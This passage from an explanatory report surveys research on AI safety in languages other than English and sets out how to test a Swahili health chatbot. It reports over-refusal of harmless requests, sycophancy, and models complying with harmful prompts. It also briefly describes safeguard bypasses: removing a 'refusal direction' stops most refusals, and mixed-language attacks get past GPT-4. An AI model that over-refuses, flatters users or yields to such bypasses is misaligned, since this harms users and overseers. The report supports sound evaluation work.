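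The share of the remaining prompts with a τ larger than the general effect of the language was 44% in Javanese, 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The prompts with the largest gaps were often about physical crimes such as theft or weapon use. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often giving a safe reply on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. This is a reason for caution about any test that sends each prompt only once, as the government exercise did.

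### Models that were least safe in English

Twenty-two configurations were least safe in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic. The Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of prompts in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models followed the older pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

The figure of 22 depends partly on how many settings the researchers ran for each model. When they kept one standard setting per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16, about the same proportion. But four xAI models still have a lot of influence on a sample that small. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was only about 3%, so its result is based on fewer failures.

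A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't help with it, as the Llama 2 figures showed. Koyejo and colleagues checked whether this explained the Grok result by having GPT-4.1 mini look for replies in which Grok hadn't understood the language. It found them in about 4% of Javanese cases and 2% of Swahili ones. Excluding these replies raised the Javanese unsafe rate only from 15.4% to 16.1%, compared with 22.3% in English. The check counted any reply that engaged with the content as understanding, so it could have missed replies in which Grok had only partly understood. The researchers also read 300 prompts and replies, and found detailed answers in English alongside short refusals in low-resource languages.

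A second set of prompts, from *All Languages Matter*, gave a similar total: English was least safe in 22 of 53 configurations, this time including eight from OpenAI. Which language is least safe can therefore depend on the prompts as well as the model. The researchers have no explanation for the reversal, but they suggest that companies may have trained for different balances of helpfulness and safety.

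### The small effect of translation quality

Poor translation accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ in this study, so it explains little of the gaps between languages. Native speakers rated 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found noticeable problems in 11%, but most of these had little effect on the results.

A few translation errors greatly changed the meaning of the prompts. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", and a question about drugging somebody's drink became one about drinking it. The hot-wiring prompt had the largest τ of all in Swahili, where no native speaker had rated the translation. It would be unwise to treat that number as a finding about Swahili until somebody checks the wording.

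Some prompts did not transfer even when the translation was perfect. Native speakers reviewed 30 of these with very large gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12. One asked for an American politician's Social Security number, which may mean little to a Bengali speaker who has never needed one.

### Predicting results in a language nobody has tested

The researchers also tested the equation on each language in turn after fitting it to the other nine. They measured its predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response gets a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The equation averaged 0.875, and its lowest score for any language was 0.765. A simpler method that used only each model's overall unsafe rate scored 0.701.

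This is a good result, but it could mislead a company that hoped to skip Swahili tests. AUC measures only ranking, so it can stay the same even if every prediction is far too optimistic. A language with an unsafe rate of 2% and one with a rate of 20% could both have an AUC of 0.875. The equation did equally well without τ, since nobody can estimate the problems peculiar to Swahili without Swahili data. Its predictions relied on which models were generally weak and which prompts were hard in other languages.

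The company could use this method to choose which prompts to translate first, but it would still need Swahili responses to estimate the Swahili unsafe rate. Switching to a model from a different company would add more uncertainty, since the AUC fell to 0.834 when the researchers left out a whole model family.

### Results for newer models

The benchmark *AIR-BENCH Live* (July 2026) compared models' scores on English prompts with their scores on prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 out of 1 on both. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the four-language set. Because English made up a quarter of that set, this average understates the gap between English and the other three languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so its average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49. DeepSeek V3.2,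 DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the full set than in English.

A model that gets full marks in every language might still show differences between languages on a harder test, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 already have successors. Still, none of these results shows a gap close to the one Shen and colleagues measured in GPT-4, between 2% and 38%.

Some open models now do well too. *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026) tested them on English prompts, on translations, and on versions rewritten for the local culture. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS complied with around 1% of harmful prompts or fewer in all three. GPT-OSS achieved this partly by refusing too much. Its 20-billion-parameter version refused between 32% and 45% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Qwen3.5-27B was one of the few models that rarely gave unsafe responses and rarely refused harmless requests, on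 at least one of the benchmarks.

Rewriting prompts for the local culture had no consistent effect. It made one model, Apertus-8B, less safe in all eight of the paper's example languages, but made three others safer in most of them.

Outside English, a model can also refuse fewer harmful requests or more safe ones. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that one model refused 94% of a set of harmful requests in English but only 74% in Turkish. Another refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language, but it wrongly refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in other languages. A test made up only of harmful prompts would miss this second problem, which might lead a health chatbot to turn away a parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous.

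### Whether languages share one refusal signal

Researchers have looked inside models to explain these differences. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers. Using English prompts throughout, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) calculated the average list for harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference is called the refusal direction. Removing it from chat models' calculations made them stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

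Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested the effect of removing and adding refusal directions in 14 languages. Removing the direction calculated from English made models comply with harmful prompts far more often in every language. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai also raised compliance, to around 90% or more in most languages. In Yoruba, Gemma 2 already complied with 57% of harmful prompts, and removing the English direction raised this to 87%. Adding the English direction lowered compliance to 28% in Yoruba and to zero in most other languages.

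These experiments suggest that a model uses a single refusal mechanism in every language. The paper explains the remaining failures by proposing that models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English, so the mechanism doesn't always switch on. Its measurements support this only in part. On its scale, where a higher number means clearer separation, Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. The paper attributes the Yoruba score to harmful prompts that sit close together without being well separated from harmless ones, so this measure can't be used to predict how safe a model is in a given language.

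Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in August. They worked with Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Twi, and calculated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts separately in each. They then measured how much of the English refusal direction appeared in it:

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

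The dot stands for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A retained share of 100% means harmful prompts push the model towards refusal as strongly as they do in English. Zero means they don't push it towards refusal, and a negative share means they push it away from refusal.

The share was below 10% for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%. In Mistral, the share for Swahili was about −7%. Native speakers who read the outputs also found Llama comparatively good at refusing in Swahili, while Mistral understood at least one harmful request and still answered it in fluent Swahili. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) takes a similar view of low-resource languages in general.

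The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues changed the refusal signal and observed what the model did, while Oppong and colleagues measured how strongly prompts trigger the signal in normal use. The signal can produce refusals in every language even if harmful prompts in some languages fail to trigger it.

They also chose their prompts differently. Before calculating each direction, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that the model showed little sign of refusing. Oppong and colleagues did not, so their averages would include many prompts that never triggered a refusal. Wang and colleagues found the closest match between languages around layer 12 of Llama 3.1, whereas Oppong and colleagues report their main results for layer 16.

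The results for African languages are correlations, and they come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots. The models also split text in some scripts, especially the one used for Amharic, into so many fragments that the measurements could be distorted. Still, the Swahili figures from Llama and Mistral show that a shared mechanism does not guarantee safety in Swahili. A supplier citing such a mechanism as evidence of safety in Swahili would need to show that harmful Swahili requests activate it in the specific model being supplied.

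### When safety training carries over

Shen and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on safety examples translated into several languages. Training on example answers reduced the harmful rate by 20 points in high-resource languages and by about 10 in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning reduced it by 11 and 2 points, respectively. Training on examples from one low-resource language at a time didn't help in either group of languages. They concluded that the model had seen too little text in low-resource languages before safety training for that training to work well.

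Later work has had more success, though results vary by model even with the same training data. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tested safety training that used only high-resource languages. After this training, Gemma 2 (9B) complied with 1.16% of harmful prompts on one multilingual benchmark, while Qwen3 (8B) complied with 5.88% on that benchmark and 23.39% on MultiJail. Adding examples from other languages made the results more stable.

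In at least one case, training on English examples alone made models safer in other languages. *One Anchor for All* (2026) studied models that handle both images and text, identified the small parts of the network that respond to unsafe content in several languages, and retrained only those parts. This method is more targeted than ordinary refusal training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary refusal training in English would also improve safety in other languages.

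Safety filters may need training in only a few languages to work in many. *CultureGuard* (2025) trained classifiers, which sort text into safe and unsafe, on between 2 and 12 languages and tested them on 20. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of training languages from two to four, and the classifiers did about as well on languages left out of training as on those included. A company whose model doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests in Swahili might get some protection from such a filter, provided it tests the filter in Swahili.

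Further training can also undo earlier safety training. Lemofouet and colleagues describe experiments in which teaching a model a new language weakened its refusals, even though the examples were harmless. This is a risk for the Kenyan service, because a company might well train its model on Swahili medical conversations to improve its Swahili. The company should then repeat its safety tests in both Swahili and English.

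Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, offer evidence that the choice of training languages matters more than model size. They gave six open models pairs of prewritten replies in 38 languages, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing or declining, and recorded which reply the model gave the higher probability. All six favoured agreement 11 to 36 percentage points more often in languages almost absent from training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource languages. In other low-resource languages, Gemma 3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M, whose developers had trained them with such languages in mind, showed almost no difference from high-resource ones.

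The gap varied little by topic. For Qwen 2.5, it was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on dangerous ones such as illegal activities. The method avoids garbled replies, but it measures which of two sentences a model prefers, and the model might write something quite different when answering freely.

### Whether low-resource languages are always less safe

GPT-4 was less safe in low-resource languages in 2023, but the common claim that this is true of models in general is wrong. The simplest evidence is the share of harmful prompts that Wang and colleagues found three older open models complied with.

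| Language | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Safety was far worse in Yoruba than in the other languages, which fits the rule that models are less safe in languages with less available text. But all three models were less safe in Japanese and Korean than in Thai or Polish, which the amount of text doesn't explain. Koyejo and colleagues even found whole families of models that were safer in Swahili and Bengali than in English.

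Some of the evidence for the rule is also weaker than it looks. Faruna reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The test used only 14 prompts per language. The English ones were blunt requests, while many of the others presented the request as a story or cultural research. The grading program also looked for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. The drop may be real, but this test can't show how large it is.

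A model may give fewer harmful replies in another language because it misunderstands the requests, not because its safety training holds there. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to write English summaries of harmful requests in different languages. The models identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10% to 48% of those in four lower-resource languages. They also gave harmful replies less often in those languages, at 52.7% against 64.3% in English. Genuine refusals made up 70.1% of the harmless replies in English, but as little as 23.3% in other languages. In larger models, genuine refusal remained the most common reason for a harmless reply in every language.

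A small model that seems safe in Swahili because it misunderstands harmful requests may become more dangerous when its developer improves its Swahili, so the company should count refusals and misunderstandings separately. Misunderstandings are also bad for patients.

Safety results in Swahili depend heavily on the model. OpenAI's smaller models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, while Grok was safer in Swahili than in English. Llama kept some of its English refusal signal in Swahili, but Mistral didn't. The company can't infer its unsafe rate from Swahili's status as a low-resource language, so it has to test the model it intends to use.

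Those tests should include messages that mix Swahili and English, which is how many of the company's users would write. Lemofouet and colleagues cite attacks mixing languages within one prompt that got past GPT-3.5 67% of the time and GPT-4 40% of the time. Newer models may well resist such attacks better, but a test in pure Swahili would not show whether they do. The tests should also cover ordinary advice, since the same review describes an open OpenAI model that told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people.

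## Designing a safety test in a new language

To test its chatbot in Swahili, the company has to decide which variety of Swahili to test, write prompts, find reviewers, run the prompts, grade the replies and report the results. A mistake at any of these steps can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. The ten-language exercise by government institutes is a useful guide because Vij and colleagues recorded what went wrong in each language as well as the scores.

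### Languages, dialects and scripts

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed tiers of language coverage for testing weapons and cyberattack risks. It would choose the top-tier languages by number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse the model, the material available, and the variety of language families and scripts. The Forum is an industry body whose members would have to pay for this testing, so the tiers reflect what developers find practical, not how much testing users need. Swahili might get only the "minimum safety floor" the Forum suggests for low-resource languages, but a company launching in Kenya needs full testing in Swahili whatever tier its supplier puts the language in.

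The company also has to choose a country and a style of writing. Swahili is an official language in Tanzania and Uganda as well as Kenya, and advice about a clinic or an emergency number that is correct in one country may be wrong in another. The Canadian team in the institutes' exercise translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts useless because, for example, T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was out of copyright in Canada and copying it broke no law.

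Formal language is easier to translate and check, but people may not type that way. The team that tested Farsi used formal Farsi and warned that native speakers might write to a chatbot in a substantially different, informal style.

Replies in the wrong language are a common problem. One model answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half of the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. In Telugu, one model gave more than 75% of its replies in English. A test with many English replies partly measures how safe the model is in English. The Malay team suggested adding "Please respond in Malay" to each prompt, which would give cleaner data, but patients won't add that line to their questions. If the company wants the instruction, it should put it in the chatbot's system prompt so that real users get it too.

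### Translated, adapted and native prompts

Translating the English prompts is cheap, and it keeps the requests the same in both languages, which the company needs to claim that Swahili is no less safe than English. Translation errors explained little of the overall gap between languages in the Stanford study, but one wrong word can still spoil a prompt. In the institutes' Malay set, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it. Another prompt asked for a Spanish translation of the English word "Hello", but the translated prompt used the Malay "Helo" instead, and the model refused because "Helo" isn't an English word. A second native speaker who hasn't seen the English version can catch many of these errors by explaining what each prompt asks for.

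An adapted prompt keeps the request but changes the names, places, medicines and laws to local ones. The institutes told their translators to leave names such as Jane Smith unchanged, which produced prompts in a mixture of languages. Vij and colleagues now recommend adapting such details. But a different result could then come from the new details instead of the language. To tell these apart, the company can translate its adapted prompts back into English and run both versions.

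Native speakers can also write prompts from scratch. The Forum favours this because translated benchmarks contain unnatural wording and can miss harms that have no English equivalent. It also wants native speakers to write the attacks, including ones that mix languages, scripts and levels of fluency. Native prompts take longer to write and have no English score for comparison, and a small group of writers may think of only a few problems. The company could use adapted translations to compare results in Swahili and English, and native prompts to support its claims about ordinary use and attacks.

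### Harms with no English counterpart

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a challenge in late 2024 to look for harms of this kind. Over 350 people from nine Asian countries tested four models for stereotypes, in English and in regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Fifty-four of the participants were experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology who came to Singapore, and the rest took part online. IMDA asked participants to write as ordinary users would, without jailbreaks.

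Before the event, the experts discussed nine kinds of bias, based largely on an American benchmark, and voted for the ones that mattered most in their own countries. Indian experts prioritized caste, which wasn't on the list. Vietnamese experts wanted to test for prejudice against young people, because older people there generally get more respect. Even a well-translated American benchmark would have no prompts about caste, and its prompts about age would probably test for prejudice against old people.

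Some of the harms would be hard for an outsider to notice. One participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model named them Kok Wei, Siva and Razif, matching the offences to local stereotypes of Chinese, Indian and Malay men. Both the prompt and the reply were in English, so a reviewer would have needed local knowledge more than another language. In Thai, a participant gave a false and insulting meaning for an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. Thai speakers often use the idiom for somebody clever or experienced.

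Participants submitted only replies that they considered biased, and annotators agreed with them on 67.2% of the submissions in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. These percentages measure agreement between annotators and participants, not how often the models gave biased replies. IMDA nevertheless takes the difference as an indication that safeguards are weaker outside English, while noting that participants' language skills affected the result. Participants also sent different prompts to different models. They earned more points for succeeding in a single message, which probably helps explain why 86.1% of the accepted cases took only one.

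The challenge was much better at discovering kinds of harm than at measuring how common they are. To measure that, testers need to turn the discoveries into a fixed set of prompts and send it to every model. IMDA plans to build benchmarks from its data. The company could do this on a small scale by asking Kenyan nurses, pharmacists and patients what a foreign tester would miss. They might mention local remedies that people take alongside prescribed medicines, or everyday Swahili names for symptoms that a model could confuse.

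### Reviewers who know the language and the subject

The Forum considers native fluency necessary but not sufficient for reviewing high-risk subjects. A fluent Swahili speaker without medical training may miss a wrong dose, and a British pharmacist reading a translation may miss a misleading phrase. Ideally, each reviewer would know both Swahili and medicine. If the company can't find enough such reviewers, it can pair a clinician with a native speaker, but this costs more per reply and the two may misunderstand each other.

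If only one person reviews the replies, nobody can see how much the result depends on that person. Only one native speaker annotated the Telugu replies in the institutes' exercise. The Korean team had four reviewers, who often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same reply again. IMDA gave its annotators half a day of training on borderline cases, yet they still found it hard to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful". The company should have at least two people grade a sample of replies independently, and treat frequent disagreement as a sign that its definition of harm is unclear.

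The reviewers also shouldn't know which model wrote a reply or how the model judge graded it. In the institutes' exercise the reviewers could see both, and the Japanese team recommended hiding this information in future.

### Repeated runs, with and without the product's safeguards

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single run can miss a prompt that only sometimes gets an unsafe reply. If a prompt gets an unsafe reply 10% of the time, one run will miss the problem 90% of the time, five runs 59% and ten runs 35%. The institutes graded one run per language, after a few repeat runs in English and Japanese gave consistent results. The repeat runs give some reassurance about the averages, but different prompts can fail in each run without changing the average.

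On a fixed budget, adding new prompts usually improves an estimate of the overall rate of unsafe replies more than repeating old ones, because ten replies to one question reveal little about other questions. Repeats are most useful for the most dangerous requests, where the company needs to know whether a safe reply was luck.

The Forum also proposes testing the model and the finished product separately. Suppose the bare model gives unsafe replies to 10% of harmful requests in both English and Swahili. The product's filter catches 90% of these replies in English but only 40% in Swahili, so users receive unsafe replies to 1% of harmful requests in English and 6% in Swahili. Testing only the model would miss this gap, and testing only the product would not show that the filter caused it. With both results, the company would know to fix the filter before paying for more safety training. IMDA's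 *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) took a step toward this by having over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries test whether finished apps leaked data.

### How often model judges disagree with people

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so most testers give at least some of the grading to a model judge. In the institutes' exercise, human reviewers disagreed with the judge more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages.

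| Language | Disagreement between judge and reviewers |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The judge did worst in Japanese, which has plenty of training text, while Swahili was among the four languages with disagreement of 5% or less. This is mildly encouraging for the company, but the evidence comes from one judge and very few reviewers. The Kenyan team also reported mistakes in both directions, including safe replies that the judge marked as unsafe and a refusal beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") that the judge didn't classify as a refusal.

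The judge and the human reviewer disagreed most often about replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. When a model was asked whether somebody could run a DNA test on a named man's hair, it explained what the test needed and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the reply because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test. In Telugu, the judge accepted step-by-step instructions for a deepfake advertisement because they ended with a short section on ethics.

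The company should tell its judge to ignore disclaimers and ask whether a patient who followed the advice could come to harm. Otherwise, the judge might pass a reply that gives a wrong dose because it includes a disclaimer. The company should also check the guidelines it gives to human reviewers. The Cantonese reviewer had to accept a reply that explained how to make fake news videos of a public figure, because the guidelines allowed such content with a disclaimer.

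*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), an early summary of the exercise, reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until human reviewers found errors, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi.

Researchers often skip this check in the languages where they most need it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with people or reference answers in at least one language, sometimes only English. One team built a judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers had no such comparison, and three of those used the judge on low-resource languages. The review covers papers published up to November 2025.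 Newer judges may do better, but the company can find out only by testing its judge on Swahili replies.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the company knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the unsafe rate. A judge's sensitivity is the share of unsafe replies that it marks as unsafe, and its specificity is the share of safe replies that it marks as safe. The rate the company observes is made up of the unsafe replies that the judge catches and the safe replies that it wrongly flags:

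observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. For example, a judge might mark 6% of replies as unsafe in both English and Swahili but miss many more unsafe replies in Swahili.

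| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Observed unsafe rate | 6% | 6% |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Corrected unsafe rate | 4.3% | 6.9% |

The two scores are identical, but the chatbot is actually about 60% more likely to give an unsafe reply in Swahili.

The Japanese results show how large the correction can be. Reviewers and the judge both graded 400 replies from each model to AILuminate benchmark prompts.

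| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable replies, according to reviewers | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Number of these that the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Sensitivity | 51% | 37% |
| Unacceptable rate, according to the judge alone | 10.3% | 2.8% |

The judge raised no false alarms, although this may be partly because the reviewers could see its verdicts. A company whose staff read only the replies the judge flagged would have missed 40 of Model 1's 81 unacceptable replies, though the Japanese team thought the judge showed promise for screening. For both models, the judge had classed every unacceptable reply it missed as an acceptable answer. Reviewers found nothing unacceptable among the 217 replies it had classed as refusals. A company short of reviewers could therefore have them concentrate on the answers the judge accepts and check fewer of the replies it classes as refusals.

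The correction can fail if the company measures the judge on replies that differ from those in the test. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when unsafe replies are more common in the human-graded sample than in the test, but it assumes that the judge recognises them equally well in both. Sensitivity measured on English replies shouldn't be used for Swahili ones, and a judge that spots bomb-making instructions may still miss a wrong dose. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against using one model's figures to correct another's by default. If the Japanese testers had used Model 1's sensitivity for Model 2, they would have estimated an unacceptable rate of 5.4% instead of 7.5%. With only 30 unacceptable replies, though, the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance.

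The corrected rate is also uncertain. Suppose that the judge marks 60 of 1,000 Swahili replies as unsafe, and that the company got the Swahili accuracy figures above by testing the judge on 100 unsafe and 100 safe replies. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible true rates) from 0% to about 12%. With 1,000 safe replies instead of 100, the range narrows to between about 4% and 10%. When most replies are safe, even a small error in the measured specificity changes the estimate a lot, so reviewers need to grade many safe replies as well as unsafe ones.

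Reviewers may get a more precise estimate of the unsafe rate by grading the test replies themselves. Lee and colleagues compared this approach with using the same number of human grades to correct an automated judge that can grade unlimited replies. By their formula, if the judge is right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe replies, human grading alone is more precise when the true unsafe rate is below about 17%. If the judge is right 98% of the time, the threshold falls to about 2%. A health chatbot should have a low unsafe rate, so unless the Swahili judge is very accurate, the company should base its main estimate on human grades and use the judge to search for further failures.

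### Reporting by language and harm

Even a separate score for jailbreaks can hide large differences between types of attack. In French, both models responded safely to more than 90% of jailbreaks that disguise forbidden words, but to only 20% of those that manipulate the format of the answer. The Forum recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, type of harm, method of attack and disagreement between reviewers.

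For the Kenyan service, the company should report results for medication questions in Swahili on their own line, separate from appointment questions and from messages that mix Swahili and English. Each line should state the number of prompts and runs, whether the prompts were translated, adapted or native, and whether the company tested the model alone or the product. If a judge graded the replies, the line should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity in Swahili and the confidence interval for the rate corrected for the judge's errors. The company should publish even the lines that rest on very few replies, because merging them into a larger group would hide the lack of evidence.

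Replies that are garbled or in the wrong language also need to be counted separately. Vij and colleagues added a "not applicable" label partway through their exercise because some replies didn't fit either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The Telugu reviewer marked many replies as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question.

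## Checking whether test users resemble the real ones

A test with careful Swahili prompts and qualified reviewers can still mislead if the people sending the prompts behave unlike real patients. A worried parent, for example, may ask about a fever without mentioning the child's age. The model may also treat people differently, for instance by answering less accurately when they write poor English. And some answers, like the advice on skipping meals, are more dangerous for some people than for others.

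The company can learn how patients use the chatbot only by watching people use it. It can check whether the model treats some patients differently from others by sending the same question from several invented users and comparing the answers. Its graders need to know something about the person who asked in order to tell whom an answer could harm.

### People using a chatbot for medical advice

A chatbot's extensive medical knowledge may not help the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK in late summer and autumn 2024. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

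Participants imagined the scenario was happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

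| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If about a third of the chatbot users named one, nearly half of the control group did. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action. All of them tended to underestimate how serious the situation was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

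In the chatbot transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 94.9% when they saw the whole scenario. Users often left out information the models needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the user never mentioned any more symptoms. Even when the model did mention a relevant condition, at most about half of users included one in their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. The conditions that users then listed were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% right.

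The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave somebody in the UK part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. The chatbot in Kenya could easily make that kind of mistake.

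Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while people using that model scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The researchers also replaced the participants with a user simulator, a language model (here GPT-4o) that plays the human user. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. They also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. With perfect prediction, a line fitted to the simulated and human scores would have a slope of 1. The slopes for the three models were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing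 a course of action. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios, but they provide no evidence that the simulator is reliable.

The three chatbots are old, and current models may be better at asking for missing details. A higher exam score wouldn't be evidence of that, because exam scores failed to predict the original problem. The participants also weren't ill. A real patient might try harder than someone paid £2.25, or might panic. Real patients also have to notice their symptoms instead of reading a description of them.

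The British participants in the control group could use a good public health website. Where patients have nothing comparable, a chatbot with the same flaws might still be an improvement, so the company should compare its chatbot with whatever Kenyan patients use now.

### How simulated users differ from people

A company can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight, but the results can overstate how well an agent performs with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The agent, GPT-5.2 in every case, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4% with people and as low as 22.2% with simulators, so a test using the simulator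 with the highest success rate would have understated the failure rate by about two-fifths.

The simulators were easier to serve than real people. GPT-4o's messages were polite 49.0% of the time, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. Simulators tended to supply names and order numbers at once, so the agent rarely had to ask for them. When something went wrong, they were more likely than people to suggest another approach and less likely to complain.

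The researchers combined such differences into a score from 0 to 100. For each habit, they compared how often the simulator showed it (M) with how often people did (H):

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The full score averages the scores for four groups of habits with two other measures: how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator matched its success rates with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent matched people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

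Using a stronger model doesn't reliably help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0, well below Gemini 2.0 Flash's 74.7. In a small experiment, the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A tougher simulator isn't necessarily more realistic either. The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate users than with people, but the researchers attributed this to those models' trouble following the task instructions.

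The success rates depend on an automatic check of whether the final database matches the expected one. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations the check marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. For the health chatbot, a similar check could confirm that the right appointment is in the system, but it couldn't show whether the patient knows when to come.

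*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) included participants from Kenya, the United States, India and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person did four shopping tasks in English with an agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen 18 tasks on which the agent's success rate with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. The figures below are for participants aged 18 to 34. The last column shows the average size of the difference between real and simulated success rates across difficulty levels.

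| Group | Agent's success rate | Average difference from simulator |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
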